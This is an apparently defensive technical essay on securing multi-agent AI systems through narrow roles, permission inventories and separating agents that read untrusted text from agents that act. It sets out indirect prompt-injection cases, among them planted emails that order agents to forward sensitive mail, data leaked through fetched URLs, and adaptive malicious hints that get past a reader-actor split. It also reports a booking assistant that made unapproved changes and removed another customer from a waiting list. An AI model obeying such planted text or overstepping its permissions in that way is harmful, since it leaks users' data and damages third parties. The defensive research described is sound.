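# Reducing the attack surface of multi-agent AI systems with narrow roles and permissions

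## What an attacker can exploit in a system of AI agents

A multi-agent AI system divides a job among several agents, each of them a language model that can read data, call software tools and pass work to other agents. Companies use such systems to answer mail, write code, approve purchases and maintain computers. An attacker who steers one agent gains some of its powers, such as reading the data it has access to or spending money it is allowed to spend. One way to limit the danger is to give each agent a narrow role and only the permissions that role needs. The idea comes from operating-system security and is decades older than language models. How well it works for AI agents depends on some peculiarities of the models.

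### The agent loop

People have used the word "agent" to mean many things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

In an AI office assistant that reads a company's mail and sends replies, the model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs the tools that access the mail server. When a manager types a request to answer the customers who wrote this morning, the harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, and a description of each available tool, such as searching the inbox or sending a message. The model outputs a request to search the inbox, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then processes the whole text again, now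 including the morning's mail, and outputs the next tool request, perhaps to look up an order. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool request, only a report that the task is finished.

Consequential actions are those that change state or send something out of the system. The essay *What is an agent?* divides tools into read tools, which observe the world, and write tools, which change it. That division is nearly right for security, but the category of consequential actions is more useful because it also covers leaks through tools that appear only to read. For example, an attacker can trick an agent into putting stolen data into the address of a web page that it fetches. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, lists this among the known routes for leaks.

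The same assistant can also consist of several agents. An orchestrator splits the manager's request into subtasks and assigns them to sub-agents. One reads and summarises the mail, another looks up orders, and another sends the replies. Each sub-agent runs its own loop and gets its goal from another model instead of a person. Some systems also create new sub-agents while they run, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. A sub-agent's report enters the orchestrator's prompt as text, just as an email does.

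An entitlement is a permission the platform grants an agent to use a tool, a function, or a range of data, or to call another agent. An agent's authority is wider and covers everything the agent can cause to happen, including through other agents. The mail reader may have no tool for sending anything, but if the orchestrator acts on its summaries, whoever controls the summaries has some control over what gets sent.

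### Instructions hidden in content

Suppose one of the morning's emails comes from a stranger and contains hidden instructions to collect the most sensitive messages in the inbox and forward them to an outside address. The harness pastes this email into the prompt like any other. If the model follows the instructions, the stranger has used the company's mail account without logging in.

This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the assistant will read it instead of addressing the assistant directly. In an early account, *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions".

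Mixing data with commands is an old flaw. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so people could command the switches by whistling into the phone. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, writes that the flaw lasted until AT&T gave the signals their own channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The fix was to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data.

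Nobody has an equivalent cure for language models. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that doesn't separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the manager's request and the stranger's email are all in that sequence, and any of them can shift the prediction. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed, and advises designers to reduce the impact of attacks as well as their likelihood.

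A further difficulty is that a useful agent must follow some of the instructions it finds in content. If a customer writes to ask for the invoice to go to a different department, a good assistant sends it there. Tool documentation is also outside text, and it is supposed to change what the agent does. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They add that current agents cannot reliably establish where an instruction came from.

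### Four sources of harm

A third party can plant text without an account with the company, as long as they can put it somewhere an agent will read it, such as an inbox, a web page, or a shared document.

A malicious user who already has access to an agent can ask it to do things the user isn't permitted to do. The Australian guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. A filter for hidden commands is little help here, because the insider makes the request openly. Splitting such a request among several agents can also change whether any of them refuses it, because each sees only part of it.

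A compromised agent or plug-in is inside the system from the start. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a tool returns its results straight into the model's prompt, so a tool under an attacker's control is both hostile code and a source of injected text. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's power to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a compromised sub-agent spreading malicious instructions through a whole pipeline because its peers trust it.

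An AI agent can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

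A missing permission blocks an action whatever made the agent try it. An assistant that cannot edit other people's bookings cannot remove those people from a list, whether by mistake or on a stranger's orders. A detector for planted commands, by contrast, would have found nothing at the gym. However, an agent can still do harm with the permissions it needs.

### Attack surface and blast radius

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it, together with the actions the attacker can cause through them. The blast radius is the most damage that one compromised or mistaken agent can do. David C's article suggests a blunt way to estimate the damage from prompt injection, which is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools and ask what the worst outcome would be.

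Narrowing an agent's role and permissions can remove ways for an attacker to get in or limit what an attacker can do once inside. If the office assistant loses its web search, nobody can reach it through a search result any more. If it keeps the search but loses the right to send mail outside the company, an attacker can still get in by every route but can do less. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that an injection with limited impact on a tightly sandboxed agent could leak data from one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

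Splitting one agent into several can reduce the blast radius of each agent while widening the attack surface of the system. The Australian guidance warns that every component widens the attack surface, and each message between agents gives an attacker another place to insert text. Five agents with one tool each may each have a smaller blast radius than a single agent with five tools, but together offer more ways in. If the agents act on each other's messages without checks, the blast radius may not be smaller at all, because an attacker who controls one agent also gains control of the others' tools.

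### Three older ideas

Least privilege is the principle that a component should have only the authority its job needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated it for every program and every user of a computer system, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Even when a system follows this principle, an attacker who takes over a program gets the privileges the program needs to work. For example, an attacker who takes over an agent that answers mail can send mail.

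A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers shared a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that directory.

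Every check in this story worked as its designers intended. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. To stop people from using a program's authority to do what they could not do themselves, he proposed capabilities, which the glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper defines as unforgeable tickets that prove a right of access to a particular object. The customer would have to supply a ticket for the output file, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file could not send output there.

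The office assistant is in the compiler's position because it holds the company's credentials and has a stranger's text in its prompt. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could fix the compiler by tying each write to the right source of authority, but a model's next action depends on the whole prompt, so they can't reliably trace it to the sentence that caused it.

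Privilege separation divides a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the power to do harm. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied it to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Previously, the process that handled each network connection kept superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, until the connection closed, so a single programming error in it could give an attacker those rights. In the new design, an unprivileged process handles all the network traffic and has no access to the file system until the user has logged in. For anything that requires privilege, it sends a request to a second process, the monitor, which checks the request against a short table of what is allowed at that stage and shuts down if the request is invalid. The requests are narrow. For instance, the exposed process can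 request a digital signature, but the signing key never leaves the monitor. Ideally, an attacker who exploits an error can only deny service to himself.

A designer of agents can copy this by letting one agent read the mail while another part of the system holds the power to send. How well this protects the system depends on the monitor. The OpenSSH monitor is ordinary code that accepts a few fixed types of request. If the monitor is instead a second language model that reads free text from the first, the attacker's words may reach it too. More generally, Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a checker that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

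### What "small" can mean

The claim that small agents are easier to secure can mean at least three things, and the arguments for them differ.

An agent can be small in its entitlements, its task or its model. An agent is narrow if it has few entitlements, whatever model it runs on. This directly limits the damage it can do, provided that it cannot get around the limit through other agents. A short task usually puts less outside text into the prompt and lets the platform withdraw permissions sooner, but it can still be dangerous, since paying an invoice may take one step. A small model has few parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Using one does not limit the damage, since even a small model can wipe a server if it has an administrator's password. Whether a small model is easier or harder to steer with planted text is a question for experiments.

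### Two test measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign task success is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, and it shows how much a defence interferes with normal work. Both measures are necessary because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment with simulated mail, chat, travel and banking tools, which later researchers have also used. Each security test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker's text is in data that the agent will read. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it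 sent the attacker money. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They also report how often the agent completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects.

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore adds a measure called Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. With *p* at 5%, ten attempts give the attacker about a 40% chance and a hundred give more than 99%. An attacker can send a hundred emails very cheaply, though real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide.

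The success rate also doesn't measure damage, since forwarding a newsletter and emptying a bank account each count as one success. When a designer removes an agent's payment tool, attacks that need the tool start to fail even though the model is as easy to steer as before. A lower rate can therefore come from a model that resists planted text or from an agent with less for an attacker to abuse. To tell which, a tester must also record whether the model tried to follow the planted text.

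## Listing what each agent can read, reach and change

Limiting agents' permissions starts with an inventory, because a company can't tell whether an agent has too much authority until it has listed what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, advises companies to list every agent, including pilots, with its owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The inventory for a multi-agent system needs a little more detail, because its agents can also reach one another.

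### What to record

The entries for two agents in the office assistant might look like this (an invented example):

| | Mail reader | Reply sender |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and functions | Search inbox, open message | Look up order, send message |
| Credentials | Read-only token for the support mailbox | Send-only mail token, order database login |
| Readable data | All support mail | Orders, customer notes |
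| Network destinations | Mail server | Mail server, order database, any recipient's address |
| Shared memory | Writes customer notes | Reads customer notes |
| Agents it may call | None | None |

The credentials row should list everything the login allows on the mail server or database, which is often more than the agent's tools use. The memory row should list both the agents that read the memory and those that write to it. Here the reply sender never opens an email, but it reads notes written by an agent that does, so a stranger's words can reach it without passing through the orchestrator. Chu describes a delayed case, in which an agent retrieves a document in a routine web search, and the document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session.

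A list that people update by hand soon becomes outdated. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that financial institutions generate it from the agents' configuration files. A program scans the files after every change and on a schedule, and records each agent's model, tools, prompt version and declared dependencies on other agents. From these records it builds a graph of which agents depend on which. If an agent depends on something that isn't on the list, the program flags it for a person to review. This keeps the list current, but the scan misses anything the files don't declare.

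### Why a tool's name understates its authority

A shell is one entry in a list of tools, but it can run any program that the agent's account can run, so it may be able to delete files, contact outside servers and read stored passwords. A tool called "query orders" may send the database any command the model writes, and it can then erase orders if the login allows that. An access token for a mail service may cover every mailbox in the company, even if the developer only wanted the agent to check one.

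Familiar products can also give an agent broad access that is easy to miss. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Through that one server, an agent could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that could expose the private code. Browser agents are even harder to describe, because their tools are often just clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues call it nonsensical to write a security policy at that level. A click may post a comment or delete a project, so a useful inventory entry has to list the websites and the accounts the browser is logged in to.

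*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares what agent skills declare with what they can do. Skills are folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows with whatever privileges it already has. Of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, half showed evidence that they could run shell commands and 13% that they could access credentials. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. On one marketplace, 88% of the skills that listed tools did so. The gap is large, although the exact percentages are uncertain because a language model inferred most of these capabilities by reading the files.

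The declaration also pre-approves the listed tools, which removes confirmation prompts, but it doesn't stop the agent from calling others. As Pandey and colleagues point out, even an accurate declaration can't limit what happens inside a shell. For a shell, the inventory should record what the operating-system account can read, change and contact.

For other tools, it is more practical to list functions than products. "Ticket system" becomes "search tickets", "change a ticket", "send a ticket outside the company" and "administer the system". OpenAI also distinguishes between approving a familiar service and approving every action it offers.

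### Three labels for each function

Each function then gets up to three labels, according to whether it returns untrusted input, returns private data, or performs a consequential action. Searching the inbox gets the first two, because the inbox contains both strangers' messages and the company's own. Sending a message gets the third, and a calculator gets none. Fetching an arbitrary web page gets the first and third, because the page is untrusted and the request can leak data.

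Messages from other agents need labels too. The mail reader's summary, for example, counts as untrusted input for the orchestrator.

Some cases are arguable, and Iyer and Babu (2026) offer a sensible way to settle them in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They graded 100 simulated office tools as low, medium or high risk, based on what each tool does rather than its name. Two people graded the tools separately, and where they disagreed, the higher grade was used. One disagreement was about a calendar update, which sounds harmless but could move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu reasoned that grading a tool too high only adds an authorisation step, while grading it too low can expose a dangerous power.

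However, their scale rates searching and reading as low risk because it grades tools mostly by the changes they make. An inbox search changes nothing, but it exposes the agent to both the attacker's text and private data. The three labels record both kinds of exposure.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The labels make it possible to spot dangerous combinations. Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when one agent can read private data, take in text that an attacker may have written, and send information out. An attacker can then steal the data by planting instructions in that text. He advises avoiding the combination entirely. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, and he notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route for sending data out.

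Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It lists three properties, and says that within one session an agent should have at most two of them:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, and the agent can't start a new session with an empty prompt partway through, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta's example is an assistant that reads mail and sends replies. Its developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by keeping it away from sensitive data and systems. To limit C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person approve each draft.

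An agent's configuration can also change during a session. The agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any text an attacker planted would still be in its prompt, but could no longer cause a leak.

The two rules differ most clearly on damage that doesn't involve theft. For example, an agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can restart or delete production servers, but can't send data out, doesn't have the lethal trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties, because production servers are sensitive systems and deleting one changes state. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's broader coverage as a fix to his own rule, which covers only data theft.

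He then objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and changes things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

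The reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on how a developer interprets "sensitive". The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list had write access to a booking system. A developer who didn't consider gym bookings sensitive would have concluded that the agent lacked property B, and the rule would have allowed it to act without supervision. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. Both rules also apply to one agent at a time, but a team can have all three properties even if no single agent has them all.

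### Measuring the attack surface

A number showing whether one design exposes less than another would be useful. Security researchers worked on this for ordinary software long before agents. Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues developed the idea into a metric in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007), and Manadhata and Wing later published the metric in a journal as *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011).

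The metric covers the methods (functions), communication channels and stored data that an attacker could use to send data into a program or get data out of it. Each item's score is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it. In the 2007 report's comparison of mail servers, a function that runs with full control of the machine has a damage value of 5. Its score is 5 if anyone can reach it without logging in (an effort of 1), but about 1.7 if it requires a login (an effort of 3). The metric adds up the scores separately for methods, channels and data.

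The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can determine the result. Manadhata and colleagues compared the methods of two file-transfer servers under different weights. With small gaps between privilege levels, ProFTPD scored 350 and Wu-FTPD 445. With larger gaps, ProFTPD scored 1,785 and Wu-FTPD 1,672, so ProFTPD went from looking safer to looking riskier.

An attacker can enter an agent system through functions that return untrusted input and do damage through functions that take consequential actions. The effort required is that of planting text where an agent will read it, which is close to zero for a public inbox and higher for an internal wiki.

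Iyer and Babu tried both a plain and a weighted count of risky tools. Of their 100 tools, 26 carried medium or high risk. Weighting medium-risk tools at 1 and high-risk tools at 4 gave a total of 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools and 3 medium ones. They then tested ways of hiding tools from a simulated agent that obeyed every planted instruction it had the tools to carry out. A filter that showed only the ten tools best matching the user's request cut the average number of risky tools visible to the agent by 90%, from 26 to 2.66, but every attack still succeeded. The researchers had written the tasks so that a dangerous tool would look relevant, and the filter therefore kept the tool the attacker was targeting.

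Reducing the total weight of an agent's permissions doesn't necessarily reduce the security risk by the same percentage, because an attacker may need only one of the permissions that are left. However, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) assigns 15 office permissions weights from 1 to 3, for a total of 31, and treats removing 85% of the weight as closing 85% of the security risk.

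A count of tools can also overstate risk. An agent with thirty tools for looking up exchange rates is less dangerous than one with a single tool that can place trades without approval. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap how much tools can add to an agent's risk score, so that a large number of tools can't by itself move the agent into a higher risk tier.

Some newer measures use paths instead of totals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines "privilege-escalation distance" as the smallest number of steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization between agents, describes methods that treat the blast radius as every resource a subject can reach in a graph of permissions. These measures are more relevant to multi-agent systems because labels on single tools, as Iyer and Babu acknowledge, miss dangers that arise only when an agent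 uses several tools together.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent reads customer emails, documents uploaded by customers, and product reviews, all of which are untrusted. It also has four consequential functions that let it send messages, issue refunds, change orders and delete records. Text from any of the three sources could trigger any function, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 direct source-to-action pairs. Removing the refund function would leave 9.

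Suppose the work is split between a reading agent, which gets the three untrusted sources and none of the consequential functions, and an acting agent, which gets the four functions and none of the untrusted sources. Neither agent then has any direct pairs (3 × 0 = 0 and 0 × 4 = 0). But if the reading agent sends the acting agent free text, all 12 pairs are still possible indirectly. A review could contain an instruction to issue a refund, the reading agent could repeat it in its summary, and the acting agent could then issue the refund.

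Splitting one agent into a reader and an actor increases the privilege-escalation distance by one step, from source–agent–action to source–reader–actor–action. How much this helps depends on what the reader can pass to the actor, which the metric doesn't measure. A link that carries whole paragraphs adds the same distance as one that carries only an order number. An inventory should therefore list direct and indirect source–action pairs separately and note what kind of message connects each indirect pair.

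This count also depends on how the tools are labelled. If the reading agent can also fetch any web address, that tool is both a fourth source and a consequential function. The reading agent then has 4 × 1 = 4 direct pairs, so the division separates sources from consequential functions less completely than it seemed to.

### Signs of a poor inventory

Shared service accounts are one sign that the list doesn't match the system. A service account is a login for software instead of a person. If the mail reader and the refund agent use the same one, the order system gives both of them every permission the account has, regardless of what is on the list. OpenAI advises against shared and long-lived credentials for agents.

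Permissions that an agent never uses are another sign that its access is too broad. Comparing the inventory with a few months of logs usually reveals some. A few may be legitimate, such as access to a report that the agent produces once a year, but the agent's owner should be able to name the task. If a logged action matches no entry in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete.

The most direct test is to trace some recent consequential actions, such as ten refunds, back to the agent that took each one. OpenAI recommends keeping records that connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. If the records lead only to an account that five agents share, nobody can tell which agent issued the refund or which one to restrict.

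## Separating agents that read untrusted content from agents that act

Once the inventory shows which functions bring in untrusted text and which take consequential actions, a designer can decide how to divide the job among agents. The obvious way is by subject, with separate agents for email, calendar and files. The alternative is to divide it by exposure, so that no agent both reads untrusted text and takes consequential actions.

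### Division by subject and by exposure

Tutorials usually divide agents by subject. LangChain's *Build a personal assistant with subagents*, for example, puts a calendar agent and an email agent under a supervisor, or orchestrator. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, suggests the split for performance, because a single agent would have to choose among many similar tools and get each one's format right. The tutorial's email agent can only send mail, but a working assistant would also have to read the inbox. If the email agent does both, strangers' text enters the prompt of an agent that can send mail.

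Suppose the email agent reads the inbox and sends mail, the calendar agent reads invitations and creates events, and the file agent reads shared documents and shares files with others. A single agent that did all of this would have three untrusted sources and three consequential actions, making nine direct source–action pairs. Splitting the work by subject leaves each agent with one pair, or three in total. The email agent's pair is probably the one an attacker wants most, since it lets an incoming email trigger an outgoing one. The other six pairs remain as indirect paths, because LangChain's supervisor receives each sub-agent's final answer as free text and can pass it on.

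When agents are divided by exposure to untrusted content, as in the earlier example of a reading agent and an acting agent, no agent both reads that content and can take harmful actions. Injected text can still hijack the reading agent, but that agent has no harmful tools to call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

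The separation has to cover prompts as well as tools. If the agent that reads untrusted content shares a message history with the agent that acts, a stranger's email read by the first also appears in the second's prompt. Giving the agents different names and tool lists doesn't prevent this. A designer can still divide the acting agents by subject, so that the one that sends mail can't also delete files.

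People who use coding agents can divide a job the same way by hand. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software engineers, gives the example of fixing a fault in Kafka, a messaging system, when the fix requires some research on public forums. One session examines the private code and writes a research plan. A second session, with web search but no access to the code, follows the plan and writes up the results. A third returns to the code and makes the fix. The results file is free text from the open web, so the article tells the developer to read it before starting the third session.

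### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described a way to let an actor work with untrusted text without reading it. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is the controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

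1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and assigns it to a variable, `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt.
5. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
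6. The privileged model outputs a reply that contains the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

The privileged model receives only the names, so nothing in the email can change which tool it calls next. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the output is exactly one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

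*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies the pattern to agents that operate a screen. The privileged model receives the screen with the untrusted regions masked, and a quarantined model answers questions about what is under the mask. In a mail program, for instance, the buttons are trusted but the body of a message is not. The system blocks keyboard input while the cursor is in a masked region, so the privileged model can't copy the hidden text. When the system blocks an action, the explanation is a fixed message that never quotes the screen.

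The pattern prevents an injection from changing which action the assistant takes, but not the content of that action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant whose quarantined model drafts a reply to an email. An injection in that email can't make the assistant call a different tool, but it can change the draft, which the privileged model then sends without reading. The draft might contain private data from other messages in the quarantined model's prompt, or a new injection aimed at the recipient's own assistant.

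*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a machine-checked model to prove that a plain Dual LLM system can leak private data. In the paper's example, the quarantined model has the user's private notes in its prompt and quotes them in an answer that the system then sends out. An agent that reads untrusted content should therefore get as little private data as possible, even though it has no tools. CaMeL, a later design from Google DeepMind, adds checks on where each value came from.

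Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also use a hijacked summary to try to trick the user, for example by asking them to paste encoded private data into a website.

### A test on 649 attack emails

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) measured how much a simple split helps. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants wrote emails to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. They filtered its 461,640 submissions for successful attacks and removed duplicates, which left 22,899 texts. Against a single agent running gpt-5-mini in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, 649 of these (2.83%) worked.

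They then ran the same 649 texts against three defended designs. The first splits the agent into a reader and an actor. The reader sees the raw email and has one tool, which stores a summary. The actor can fetch the summary and send email, but never sees the original message. The second keeps a single agent that can send email, but makes it write its summary in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and any action items. The third combines the two.

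| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with structured output | 0 | 0% |

The split accounts for most of the improvement. Structured output alone did worst when the attacker's goal was to steal budget figures, with 49 of 173 attacks succeeding (28.3%), while both two-agent designs stopped all 173. This makes sense because the single agent can still call the send function after reading a persuasive email, whatever format it uses for its summary. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that adding structured output to the split helps. Zero successes in 649 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.5%.

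The baseline attack success rate is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the 649 texts, out of 22,899, that had just succeeded against the single agent. A model's output varies from run to run, so some of those texts would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. If all 22,899 texts had had the same 2.83% chance of success, rerunning the 649 would have produced only about 18 successes. The 649 were clearly more effective than that, since 92 of them also succeeded against the single agent with structured output. The true rate for the undefended agent on these texts is therefore probably between 14% and 100%, and the 323-fold improvement that Cheng and Tsao report for the split is an upper limit. Even at 14%, the split would have reduced successes from 92 to 2, which is still a large drop.

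The selection also leaves out the 22,250 texts that failed against the single agent. Nobody tried them on the two-agent design, so the full set's success rate against that design is unknown.

A bigger weakness is that nobody adapted the attacks to the defence. The participants wrote them to hijack an assistant that can both read and send email. To get past the split, an attacker has to write text that survives the reader's summary and then persuades the actor. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test such attacks, but their data suggest that one might work. They had a simple program check each summary in the combined design for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and typical injection phrases, and record matches without blocking anything. They report that injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries, and therefore the actor's prompt, although the actor didn't act on it.

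They conclude that the defence holds "regardless of how convincing any individual injection payload is". That is true of the reader, which has no send function to call. But the actor has one and reads text that an attacker can influence, so its resistance to injection depends on the model.

Cheng and Tsao also don't report how many legitimate tasks any of the designs completed, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the split interferes with legitimate work. Both work for Trend Micro, a security vendor, and recommend the design as a baseline requirement for companies. It would therefore be useful if independent researchers repeated the experiment with adapted attacks and measured how many legitimate tasks each design completes.

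### When the actor needs what the text says

Strict separation works well when the user's request already determines the actions. "Summarise my latest email" needs the same steps whatever the email contains. *Trident* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the user asks the agent to handle a caterer's emailed requests after a team event and pay from the team account. The email determines which tools the agent must call and how often, so an actor that receives no information from it can't do the job. For the most open-ended requests, such as "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish the user's intention from an attacker's.

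*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this separation reduces an agent's usefulness, using 232 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real reports on public code projects. Anyone can file a bug report, so the report is untrusted. An undefended agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs, but when the reports contained planted instructions to delete a file or write a code word into one, it followed them in 97% of cases. The researchers then split the agent so that the actor could edit the code but received nothing from the agent that read the report. No attack succeeded, but the actor fixed none of the bugs because it had no information about what was wrong.

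This comparison is stricter than Willison's pattern, which allows fixed categories. It shows what is lost without a return channel when the untrusted text is the assignment.

In Twin Agent, an Explore Agent reads the bug report and everything the Safe Agent has done so far. At each step, it can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters containing only what the Safe Agent needs for its next action. The Explore Agent's commands never run. A detector blocks hints that look like injections, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints as background information. With these hints, the system fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as the undefended agent, and none of the planted instructions succeeded, but it cost about twice as much to run.

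The results on other tasks were more mixed. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters, overall task success was 62.9%, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent, and attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. But task success fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, while it rose on the travel and banking tasks. On 60 customer-service and finance tasks from a third benchmark, attack success fell from 10% to 3.3% with one model and from 26.7% to 3.3% with another.

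Hu and colleagues also attacked their own design with knowledge of how it works, which Cheng and Tsao did not do. They used one model to write and refine 20 malicious hints of at most 100 characters each, then planted text in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them word for word. The Explore Agent did so every time. Over complete tasks, the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). In one of those 11 cases, the hint was that `main.py` failed to load because a required string was missing from the end of the file. This reads like an ordinary bug description, so the detector and the Safe Agent had little evidence that it was malicious.

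When the researchers reran the 11 successful cases five times each, none of the 55 runs succeeded. Success was largely a matter of chance, which also supports the doubt about Cheng and Tsao's baseline. But an attacker can file more reports, and if each has an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 62% of the time. Hu and colleagues say the design has no formal guarantee.

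### What the reader may send back

The designer has to choose what can pass from the reader to the actor. The safest option is to let nothing the reader writes reach the actor, as in the Dual LLM pattern when the actor handles only variable names. This suits jobs whose steps don't depend on the content, such as showing a summary to the user or filing a document.

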